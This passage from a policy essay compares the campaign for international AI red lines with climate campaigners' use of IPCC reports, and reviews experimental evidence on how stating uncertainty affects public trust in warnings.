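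The largest of these events, held in London, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes "curated groups of experts" whose remarks staff transcribed and analysed without naming the speakers. Anonymity lets officials speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from checking who held which view or how common each view was.

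The Future Society's staff write that monitoring AI incidents can supply the evidence needed to identify, refine and enforce red lines. If so, some of that evidence doesn't exist yet, and the prohibitions that governments agreed in 2026 would need revision as incidents accumulated. Learning from incidents would work well for fraud or manipulation, where many small cases come before a large one, but less well for an engineered pandemic, because the first incident could do too much harm for governments to wait for it.

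### Three citations traced to their sources

The organisers of the Global Call write that the 2026 Safety Report "has recognized red lines as an emerging governance concept". They are probably paraphrasing one row of the report's table of nine methods for reducing AI risk. Bengio and colleagues define a red line there as a boundary "expressed as capabilities, impact, or types of use", and observe that the concept appears in public statements, initiatives and legal prohibitions. In the next sentence they mention limitations that other researchers have found, "including challenges around consensus and enforceability". They do not recommend any red line themselves.

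This citation is selective because the organisers report that the concept is in the table but leave out the reservations about an international agreement and robust enforcement, the two things the Global Call demands. "Recognized" is also a generous word for inclusion in a table that lists acceptable use policies and user vetting. The caption warns that not all of the methods will suit every developer.

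The recognition is partly circular too. Bengio and colleagues cite the Beijing statement, the EU AI Act and the Global Call itself to show that the concept appears in statements, initiatives and laws. The organisers are therefore citing a report that cites their own campaign. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also records that the Global Call has "gained traction", and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists it among initiatives on red lines. The campaign has done well to reach the expert literature within a year, but these mentions are evidence of its publicity and don't show whether a prohibition would work.

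In July 2026, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*, an article by the news agency dpa-AFX, ended by claiming that the UN panel's report "warned that AI could" do catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious people. The agency's wording matches a remark by Bengio in the press release, which Xinhua printed in full. He said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause such harm as its capabilities increase.

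The agency seems to have attributed a remark by the report's co-chair to the report itself, and it also changed the claim. The co-chair's "cannot guarantee" describes a limit of present science and would be true of many new technologies. It does imply that the catastrophe could happen, but "warned that AI could" suggests that the panel had found a way for it to happen. The change in wording does little harm here, because the panel does write in the report that the gap between AI's capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but a campaigner who copied the agency's sentence would still be attributing one man's words to forty people.

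*Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, by the civil society project CADE, shows that a short summary can preserve experts' uncertainty. It says that progress towards 2030 is uncertain and "could slow, plateau, or accelerate". In the Safety Report itself, Bengio and colleagues had written that progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically". The summary omits the possibility that progress continues at current rates and drops the word "dramatically", but it is faithful on the main point. CADE was not asking for a ban in that passage, so it had less reason than a campaigner to choose one possibility and leave out the others.

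### The brief that the campaign wanted

The organisers had hoped that the UN panel would write a thematic brief on red lines that are technically clear and verifiable. The panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered the Hugging Face incident. No brief on red lines seems to have followed by late November.

The brief still supports one of the campaigners' premises. The panel, which had not defined loss of control in July, now defines it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". It finds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) opened with the panel's starkest word, "unravelling", which the panel used to describe current protections.

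The panel separates what the incident showed from what might happen later, and according to the UN press release it "does not predict severe loss of control". It also does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI agents will remain controllable. It reviews incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, as in aviation and medicine. These are all measures for systems that people continue to build and use. Campaigners can therefore quote the brief on why present safeguards are inadequate, but they would need another source to support a prohibition.

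### How opponents and governments use the same reports

Cash and colleagues observed that people who dislike an assessment's implications tend to stress its uncertainties. The clearest attack on the UN panel instead challenged its legitimacy, an objection that better evidence would not have answered. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as Euronews (2026) reported on 13 February. The members had not yet met or written anything, so she had no stated uncertainties to quote.

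Lovelace said that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". She wanted the UN to return to its core missions instead of "attempting to regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel isn't allowed to prescribe policy, as CADE noted in a summary of the panel's July report. If Lovelace meant the panel and not the UN's work on AI in general, she wrongly attributed a policy to it, as do campaigners who cite it in favour of a ban.

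In his February 2026 foreword to the Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps", and that governments and others should address these gaps "alongside innovation". He doesn't oppose safety measures, and he also called for international cooperation. But he treats the missing evidence as a reason to do more research while development continues, whereas the Global Call's signatories treat it as a reason to set limits before the research is complete.

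Clear examples of opponents quoting either report's hedges to argue against a prohibition are hard to find. Some may exist in little-noticed lobbying papers or parliamentary debates. Opponents may also prefer to ignore an assessment rather than add to its authority by quoting it, especially in Washington, since the United States nominated nobody to the Safety Report's advisory panel and rejected the UN's panel before it began work. They could quote the remark about consensus and enforceability, which comes one sentence after the passage that the Global Call's organisers apparently relied on, in the same table entry.

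## What did the IPCC's reports do for climate campaigners?

Climate campaigners have a summary of the science that governments have agreed to line by line, and the campaign for AI red lines does not. No government has approved the text of either AI assessment, so a minister can ignore both with little consequence. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are harder to ignore, and campaigners have used them in protests, treaty talks and court cases, although global emissions kept rising.

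### How governments approve the science

Governments decide whether the IPCC will produce a report, and they approve its chapter outline. Governments and other organisations then nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau, an elected group of climate experts, chooses the authors. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2018), experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Governments comment again on the summary for policymakers before they meet to approve it.

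According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), governments give a report's summary "approval", which means they have discussed each line and reached agreement in consultation with the authors. They give the much longer underlying report "acceptance", which means they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, but don't negotiate its wording.

*Governmental Approval* describes these sessions, which usually last a week, drawing partly on De Pryck's own observations. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they may settle it with the authors in a corridor "huddle", while a bigger dispute goes to a formal side meeting. If that fails, the IPCC can record the dissent or governments can agree to delete the sentence. The authors also have some power, because changes must be consistent with the underlying chapters and overriding the authors would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In effect,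 governments can leave out a true finding much more easily than they can insert a false one, though the authors can resist deletions too. When governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 summary, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

Governments used this power at the session that approved the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) records that Saudi Arabia wanted the summary to open with a paragraph on gaps in knowledge. Saint Lucia objected, noting that the report drew on 6,000 studies, and delegates settled for a sentence saying that each section identifies its own gaps. Germany and others wanted to restore a passage on the shrinking share of coal, but Saudi Arabia, the United States and several other countries opposed singling out one fossil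 fuel. The final text covers coal together with renewables, nuclear power and gas.

Some objections improved the text. China questioned the "high confidence" given to the claim that certain scenarios could do without a particular way of removing carbon dioxide from the air, because only a few studies supported it. The authors lowered the confidence level to medium. Readers therefore can't tell whether a hedge in an IPCC summary came from a scientist or a diplomat.

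This approval process gives campaigners a text that likely opponents have already accepted. The IPCC's chair told a UN summit in 2009 that since governments had approved the latest report, they had "full ownership of its contents". Ressa's claim that the UN's AI panel had delivered only "the floor of our concern" would be easier to defend if it were about the IPCC's reports, because the governments that had to agree on them included oil exporters with strong reasons to resist alarming sentences. However, small island states also took part and pushed for stronger warnings.

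The drawback is that governments can make a summary vaguer. After an especially bitter session in 2014, authors complained that the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, large emitters and fossil fuel producers also weakened the IPCC's 2023 summary.

### The target came before the evidence

Governments adopted 1.5°C as a target before scientists discovered a danger at that level. The Alliance of Small Island States commissioned research on a 1.5°C limit in 2008, and pressure from its members and environmentalists helped get the figure mentioned in a UN climate agreement in 2010.

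Governments then arranged a two-year dialogue with more than 70 scientists, which Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* describes. The dialogue's report concluded that 2°C, the limit governments had been working with, was not a "guardrail" below which everyone would be safe. It acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust", but recommended pushing the limit as low as possible. In December 2015, the Paris Agreement set a goal of keeping warming "well below" 2°C and committed countries to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. At the same conference, governments invited the IPCC to report on what 1.5°C would involve, and the IPCC agreed in April 2016.

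AI campaigners who are told that the evidence is too weak for an international agreement can fairly reply that governments set the 1.5°C goal on admittedly weak evidence and commissioned stronger evidence afterwards. However, the goal obliged countries only to "pursue efforts", and they would probably have been more reluctant to accept a prohibition based on the same evidence.

The report that followed made the half-degree between 1.5°C and 2°C matter to people who had never thought about it. In *Special Report*, Allen, Babiker and colleagues projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. They expected the Arctic Ocean to be free of sea ice in one summer per century at 1.5°C, but in at least one per decade at 2°C. Small island states could now show other governments how much more damage the weaker target would allow.

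### From "about 45%" to "12 years"

The report's most influential number is how far emissions fall in scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. In these scenarios, net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, according to the IPCC's *Headline Statements from the Summary for Policymakers* (2018). In scenarios that keep warming below 2°C, they fall by about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070.

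The 45% came with a range of 40–60%, which covers the middle half of the scenarios that researchers had modelled. The range shows how much those scenarios differ, but it is easy to misread as a margin of error. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and one of the report's lead authors, later explained that the scenarios gave between a one-in-two and a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C.

Journalists turned this into a countdown within hours. The Guardian's launch-day report was Watts's *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (2018). Allen's own institute, the Oxford Martin School, was more careful that day, writing in *Keeping global warming to 1.5°C will require drastic change* (2018) that the world could pass 1.5°C "as soon as" 12 years from then. Protesters dropped even the word "limit". WRI's *We Have Less Time than You Think to Jump-start Climate Action*,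 an opinion piece from a US research institute, describes banners at youth marches giving the world "12 years to save the Earth".

People disagreed about where the slogan's 12 years came from. The report gave a likely range of 2030 to 2052 for reaching 1.5°C at the current rate of warming, so the world had between 12 and 34 years. Some academic critics thought the slogan used the earliest date in that range. An article in The National Interest replied that the slogan referred to the deep cuts needed by 2030. The date is 2030 in both interpretations, 12 years after 2018, which probably helped the slogan spread because people could understand it either way.

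Allen (2019), in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, rejected both meanings of "12 years". He wrote that the IPCC had not identified a boundary at 1.5°C "beyond which lie climate dragons". His best estimate for reaching 1.5°C was around 2040. Even if it happened in 2030, he argued, another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike, and he asked what they would think of the warning at that point. He also objected to "12 years to act" because it suggested that governments could wait.

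Allen supported the strikes and hesitated to criticise them because he knew that opponents of climate action would exploit his words. He also offered an argument to replace the slogan. Each year of emissions at the current rate left about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for today's children to remove. At £200 a tonne, that came to £8 trillion a year, roughly the world's annual spending on energy. Young activists could calculate their parents' share and ask them to put the money in a trust fund. This argument is better than the slogan because it will still apply after 2030, but it would be hard to condense into a few words.

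The slogan had defenders, including Wagner and Samaras (2019), who argued in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* that concrete, realistic deadlines "focus the mind and jump-start action". They had a point about policy, since halving emissions by about 2030 is a fair summary of what the scenarios require. But "the IPCC says we have 12 years" was false as a claim about what scientists had found. Campaigners could have kept the deadline and called it a target, which would have been accurate and nearly as short.

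### Two ways of using the report

Congress invited Greta Thunberg, the Swedish teenager whose solo protest in August 2018 had started the school strikes, to testify in September 2019. In *Testimony of Greta Thunberg*, Thunberg (2019) attached the 1.5°C report in place of prepared remarks. She asked members to listen to the scientists rather than to her, and then to "take action".

Nobody could accuse her of distorting the report, and the US government had helped to approve its summary. Like the report, she didn't say which action Congress should take, so politicians who preferred carbon taxes, nuclear power or research subsidies could all say they were listening to the scientists.

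Extinction Rebellion, a British group that uses civil disobedience, took the opposite approach. It launched its first campaign three weeks after the report appeared and used IPCC findings to argue that the situation was an emergency, but it demanded that Britain reach net zero by 2025. In the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios, the world reaches net zero around 2050, and the middle half of the scenarios get there between 2045 and 2055. One can argue on grounds of fairness that a rich country should move much faster than the average, but 2025 was still far outside anything the report described. The IPCC's findings therefore supported Extinction Rebellion's alarm but not its demand, and the UN panel's relationship to the Global Call for AI Red Lines is roughly the same.

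The IPCC's report gave Thunberg's strike and Extinction Rebellion a common reference that governments had already accepted, though both movements had begun before it came out. The report also affected policy. A week after its launch, British ministers asked their official climate advisers what it implied for the country's targets. The advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June 2019. The protests that spring surely helped, and it is hard to say how much the report and the protests each contributed.

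### "Note" or "welcome"?

Two months after approving the summary, governments met in Katowice, Poland, for COP24, the annual UN climate conference. Nearly all of them wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. Climate Home News' *Climate science on 1.5C erased at UN talks* reports that delegates argued over the two words for two and a half hours and failed to agree. The UN climate talks work by consensus, so the meeting produced no text on the report.

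Ruenna Haynes of Saint Kitts and Nevis said it was ludicrous that governments could not welcome "a report we commissioned in the first place" (BBC, quoted in EcoWatch's *U.S. Joins Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in Blocking Crucial Climate Report*). *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report* gives the US State Department's explanation that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement" and that the United States had not endorsed its findings. The American delegation had already entered a similar statement in the record of the approval session. Saudi Arabia's negotiator, Ayman Shasly, told Carbon Brief that delegates had agreed on a clean text in the negotiating rooms before the final meeting.

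Approval therefore doesn't stop a government from disowning a report. The United States agreed to every line of the summary in October and distanced itself from the findings within hours. But because it had approved the summary, it had to do so openly, in front of countries that were in danger according to the report, and journalists covered the dispute widely. At the end of the conference, governments settled on welcoming the report's "timely completion", which didn't commit any of them to its contents.

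ECIU's *COP24*, a commentary from a British climate think tank, argued that Saudi Arabia had refused to welcome the IPCC's report because it knew the science was right. This is possible but too convenient, since campaigners would also have claimed an endorsement if Saudi Arabia had welcomed the report.

The 45% figure did better in the end. Three years after the launch, nearly two hundred governments included this modelling result in the decision of the 2021 Glasgow climate conference. The draft decision stated that limiting warming to 1.5°C "by 2100" required a 45% cut by 2030. Allen (2021), in *“1.5 °C by 2100” in the draft decision text*, was concerned to hear that delegates had been told his report supported this sentence. "By 2100" would also cover scenarios in which temperatures rise well past 1.5°C and later fall, and the IPCC's figure did not apply to those. The final text left out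 "by 2100" and kept the 45%, without its range.

### In court

De Pryck notes that civil society groups have begun to exploit the political status of IPCC summaries by using them as legal evidence. Judges can't assess climate models, but they don't have to if the government being sued has already accepted the findings.

The Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, won the first major case of this kind. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019 on human rights grounds. The 25% figure came from the IPCC, which had concluded in its 2007 assessment that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 2°C. The government accepted the science but argued that politicians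 should choose the target.

The uncertainty helped Urgenda because the judges chose the bottom of the range. The government's plans fell short even of that, so Urgenda didn't have to prove that 40% was right. The range came from the body of the report, which governments accept but don't approve line by line. Governments had since cited the range repeatedly in decisions at UN climate conferences, and the court gave weight to that.

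In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women who argued that heatwaves endangered them. The judges relied on IPCC findings about the harm from warming and about how much the world could still emit. They held that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent limit on its emissions. The judges left the size of that limit to the Swiss authorities. Two months later both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

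The International Court of Justice went further in an advisory opinion of July 2025. Law students in the Pacific had started a campaign for the opinion, and Vanuatu led it through the UN General Assembly. The judges noted that participants agreed that IPCC reports are the best available science. They regarded 1.5°C as the main temperature goal countries had agreed under the Paris Agreement. They also found that a state may break international law if it fails to protect the climate, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production. The opinion isn't binding and doesn't forbid any particular project.

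In all three cases the claimants needed a legal duty as well as the IPCC's findings. That duty came from human rights law or climate treaties. They usually also needed a number against which judges could compare a government's conduct. Someone who sued over AI could use the Safety Report to show that a danger was foreseeable. But the government's lawyers would cite the report's disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and the judges would have no figure like 25% to apply.

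### Rising emissions, and few bans

Rising emissions are the most obvious argument against copying the climate campaigners. In its 2022 assessment of ways to cut emissions, the IPCC found that greenhouse gas emissions had continued to rise between 2010 and 2019, although growth had slowed. They dipped during the pandemic and then passed their earlier peak. By then, governments had been approving increasingly firm IPCC summaries for more than thirty years.

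This shows that governments can approve a scientific text without acting on it. The reports may still have achieved something, because emissions might have risen faster without them. If AI campaigners won line-by-line approval for a future assessment, they would have a better argument, and perhaps a court case, but the approval wouldn't restrain anybody.

The reports also support targets better than bans. There are many ways to cut emissions by 45%, and a government can keep a coal mine open if it makes larger cuts elsewhere. The scenarios differ in how much they rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and delegates specified in a footnote that the illustrative ones were not meant to be prescriptive. A campaigner who wants to stop a particular mine has to explain, without the IPCC's help, why the cuts should come from there.

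Sometimes a target leads to a ban. To meet the emissions target in the Urgenda ruling, the Dutch government closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam years earlier than planned, under a law that forbids burning coal for electricity from 2030. AI red lines don't serve a numerical target like this. Nobody proposes to cut self-copying by AI systems by a set percentage, so campaigners must defend each prohibition directly.

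### How the AI assessments compare

| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, they approve the summary line by line | No, their nominees give technical feedback | No, the General Assembly appoints the members |
| How old is the evidence? | Over a century of climate physics, with long temperature records | Mostly a few years | Mostly a few years |
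| Is there a quantity to limit? | Yes, net carbon dioxide emissions | No | No |
| Is there a treaty waiting for the findings? | Yes, the 1992 climate convention and the Paris Agreement | No | No, only a yearly dialogue between governments |
| How often do new findings appear? | Full assessments every five to eight years, special reports in between | Yearly, with short updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |

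The age of the evidence matters less to campaigners than one might expect. Many findings in the 1.5°C report were held with only medium confidence, and campaigners still used it successfully. The IPCC attaches a standard term for likelihood or confidence to its key findings, so a campaigner or a judge can see which ones are firm. It draws mainly on peer-reviewed research. Bommasani points out that the Safety Report doesn't require peer review and instead judges sources by their originality, their impact and how openly they report methods and opposing views. That is probably unavoidable in a field where companies publish important results on their own websites, but it makes the report easy for opponents to attack.

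A more serious handicap for AI campaigners is that they lack a good quantity to limit. People can measure tonnes of carbon dioxide, add them up and divide them between countries. The closest equivalent in AI is the computing power that Gladstone AI wanted to cap, but it tracks danger much less reliably than emissions track warming.

A treaty would help too. When the UN established the IPCC in 1988, it asked for a review that included "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate", according to the mandate that Bommasani quotes. Governments signed that convention four years later and have used it to put questions to the IPCC ever since, one of which led to the 1.5°C report. The UN's AI panel has no such instruction and no convention to report to. But the 1988 mandate is a useful precedent for the Global Call's organisers, who want the panel to write a brief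 on red lines that inspectors could verify.

### An "IPCC for AI"

People have proposed an IPCC for AI for several years, and the UN panel is the closest governments have come to building one. The panel adopted the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy but left out government approval. Bommasani's 2025 proposal would also leave governments out. He wants NeurIPS, the AI research conference, to run pilot projects based on the IPCC's methods. Researchers would reach agreement by reasoned discussion instead of voting, state their uncertainty in standard terms and record dissent. He thinks AI summits are too entangled in geopolitics for scientists to reach a consensus there.

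De Pryck's account of the IPCC suggests that this plan would lose an important advantage, governments' endorsement of the reports, which she considers one of the main reasons for the IPCC's standing with policymakers. A statement from NeurIPS might carry weight with researchers, but no minister would have agreed to it. Bommasani also seems drawn to official backing. He writes that the Safety Report has "the endorsement of 30 nations", but later in the same paper he says, more accurately, that 30 countries nominated its advisers.

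If governments had to approve the AI assessments line by line, the assessments might well be weaker. The United States, which rejected the UN panel before it had met, arguably has the most to lose from an alarming sentence about advanced AI. Any approval process that included the United States would need its agreement, and the UN panel's text on loss of control might be softened or cut to get it. Campaigners would have to decide whether they prefer a strong statement that governments can ignore or a mild one that governments have approved.

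Approval also takes time. The IPCC finished the 1.5°C report 18 months after its lead authors first met, which was fast by its standards. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every 4.6 months, the rate shown on the chart in the UN panel's report, it grows about fifteenfold in 18 months. Delegates would be negotiating descriptions of systems that were no longer in use.

Climate scientists have another advantage because they can measure carbon dioxide in the air without any company's permission. Researchers who want to test an unreleased AI model need its developer's permission, and creating an intergovernmental panel on AI wouldn't change that unless governments also gave the panel a right of access.

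The analogy does offer AI campaigners some encouragement. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, and every economy would have to change to stop it. Only a few companies in a few countries build the most advanced AI systems, so a ban on what they may build would directly affect far fewer people. A campaign could also borrow only the most useful part of the IPCC's procedure. De Pryck mentions proposals to handle the most contested political questions separately from the scientific assessment. Governments might likewise leave the AI assessments to the experts and approve only a page of definitions, such as what counts as an AI system copying itself. Negotiators would need those definitions for any treaty, and the definitions would go out of date more slowly than the test results.

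## Does admitting uncertainty make a warning less persuasive?

In most experiments, experts who admit uncertainty lose little or no trust, but readers react worse to vague wording and to disagreement among experts than to a stated range. This is awkward for AI campaigners because the Safety Report and the UN panel's report state most of their uncertainty in words, and the Safety Report often explains that experts disagree. Most of the experiments measure trust or belief, and people can believe a warning without supporting a ban.

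### What readers make of "very likely"

The IPCC defines its terms for likelihood as ranges of probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted the scale so that each term has its own band. Its "likely" stops at 90%, according to a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

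The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms as intended. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, by Budescu, Broomell and Por, reports their first tests, on Americans. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reports how they repeated the work with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One test sentence said that heatwaves would "very likely" become more frequent. The IPCC means a probability above 90%, but most readers took it to mean around 70%, according to a summary from Fordham University, where Budescu works.

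EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises several of these studies and concludes that people underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. Giving readers the IPCC's conversion table helped only slightly. Printing the numbers next to the words worked better. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the IPCC's, but that share had been small, so many readers probably still misinterpreted those terms.

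Budescu told SciDev.Net that cautious readings could dilute the IPCC's message. With AI, readers could err in the other direction, because many of the gravest warnings are about an unlikely catastrophe. The median estimate of 10% in AI Impacts' latest survey, for example, is at the upper limit of what the IPCC calls "very unlikely". Campaigners are not likely to use that phrase, but readers who saw it without the number would probably imagine a somewhat higher probability than the researchers had in mind.

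### Numbers cost less trust than vague words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed experiments on trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw a single figure, a second also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

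The results are easiest to compare using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a *d* of 0.75. The range lowered it by 0.17, which was not statistically significant.

The team ran four such online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and pooled the results:

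| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Range with a best estimate | −0.15 | −0.03 |

Readers had good reason to prefer the range, because "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to guess how far off the figure is.

The third experiment is probably the most useful to campaigners because it tested a very wide range, with a top more than twelve times the bottom. Participants read a news item saying that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. When the item added that the true figure lay between 17,000 and 215,000, trust in the number did not fall significantly. When the item gave the range without the 116,000 figure, trust did fall. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either.

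Van der Bles and colleagues then tested this on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, while others also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. However, these readers already thought highly of the statisticians, and the range was narrow.

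Later findings are mostly similar. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. A numerical range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect trust in the source. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, vague wording did reduce trust in the source, and the researchers advised against it.

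*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 28 studies and finds that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of them, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the studies used invented communicators, according to the paper. People reading about AI, by contrast, often know who is speaking and may already have an opinion of Bengio or OpenAI.

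Averages can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies of how Americans responded to ranges in official statements about environmental health risks. A range was a sign of honesty and competence to 25–49% of participants, and a sign of dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%. If a campaigner speaks to a hostile audience, most listeners might react like the second group.

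A bigger limitation is that van der Bles and colleagues tested facts about the past and present, which somebody could in principle measure, whereas warnings about losing control of AI are mostly about the future. The researchers noted that people intuitively distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty, and generally dislike uncertainty about the future when they have to make a decision.

### Ranges, worst cases and storms

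In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) gave a nationally representative sample of Americans different versions of a prediction about sea level rise. One version gave only the most likely figure, another added a worst case, and another added both a best case and a worst case (a rise of as little as 1 foot or as much as 4 feet).

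Howe and colleagues report in their abstract that giving both the best and worst cases raised trust in the scientists and acceptance of their message, while giving only the worst case did not. Campaigners often give only the worst case because they want people to remember it. The experiment suggests that they would seem more credible if they also stated the best case.

Some participants read the full range along with a statement that storm surges would make the damage unpredictable. The statement undermined the benefit of giving the range, according to the blog post *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*. The results held across education levels and political parties. The researchers suggested that scientists weigh which kinds of uncertainty to mention.

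That advice is uncomfortable even for climate scientists, because it could mean leaving out something true to keep people's trust. A sea level forecast is still useful if it leaves out the effect of storms. The advice is harder to follow in AI assessments, where the part that nobody can quantify is often the main finding. If Bengio and colleagues left out that the likelihood of losing control is "unusually ambiguous", they would mislead readers about the state of the science.

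### Error bars and quarrels

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, went through 68 experiments with 38,947 participants to find out why the results seemed to conflict. They sorted the experiments by the kind of uncertainty that participants had read about:

- *Deficient* uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, as in "more research is still needed".
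- *Technical* uncertainty is a range, a margin of error or a probability.
- *Consensus* uncertainty is disagreement, either among experts or between studies.
- *Scientific* uncertainty is the general possibility that later research will change the picture.

Most of the harm came from disagreement, which often lowered belief or credibility and never raised them in the experiments. Technical uncertainty had positive effects or none. There was less evidence on scientific uncertainty, but the reviewers mention focus groups in which people found it one of the most acceptable reasons for scientists to be unsure. That is mildly good news for anyone summarising AI research, where "this is the best information we have, but it may change" is nearly always true.

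Gustafson and Rice counted results by direction and did not calculate an average effect, so their review doesn't show how much disagreement reduces persuasion. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, calculated averages from 71 studies with 62,895 participants. Disagreement made people's attitudes less favourable by only 0.12 on the *d* scale, and technical uncertainty by 0.15. The technical uncertainty figure comes from only three studies, so it doesn't overturn the earlier review, but it suggests that giving a range may be riskier than that review implied. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility, by 0.09.

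The effect of disagreement also varies by topic. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) describes an experiment with 2,247 Americans that tested all four kinds of uncertainty on climate change, genetically modified food labelling and machinery hazards. Guo and colleagues report that disagreement did some harm on climate change but none on genetically modified food.

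The experiments in *Conflictive Uncertainty* directly compared ambiguous sources of medical information with sources that conflicted with each other, and found a larger effect. Participants rated the credibility of the ambiguous sources at about 49 on average and the conflicting ones at about 38, a difference of 0.5 on the *d* scale. Both ratings rose when participants learned that the sources were doctors, but the gap stayed almost the same.

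Expert disagreement tends to weaken whichever claim it concerns, so a reader who hears that experts disagree about the danger of AI may discount a campaign's warning. Gustafson and Rice cite experiments in which reports of uncertainty about vaccine safety made people doubt that vaccines were safe. Similarly, hearing that experts disagree about whether a company can control its AI systems might make people doubt the company's assurances. Campaigners may therefore do better to present the disagreement as a problem for those who say that AI is safe, as the Beijing statement does when it asks developers to prove their case.

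### Belief moves a little, support for policy hardly at all

Climate campaigners have often tried to address disagreement by telling people how much scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the largest international test of this approach, assigned 10,527 people to one of three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The second also read that 88% agree the change is a crisis, and the third read a control message.

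| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The message corrected readers' idea of what scientists think, changed readers' own beliefs slightly, and barely affected their support for policy. The effect on policy support was 0.02, which means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the message would be the stronger supporter about 51 times in 100. The evidence that it had no effect on policy support was weak, and some American studies have found one, so a small effect is still possible.

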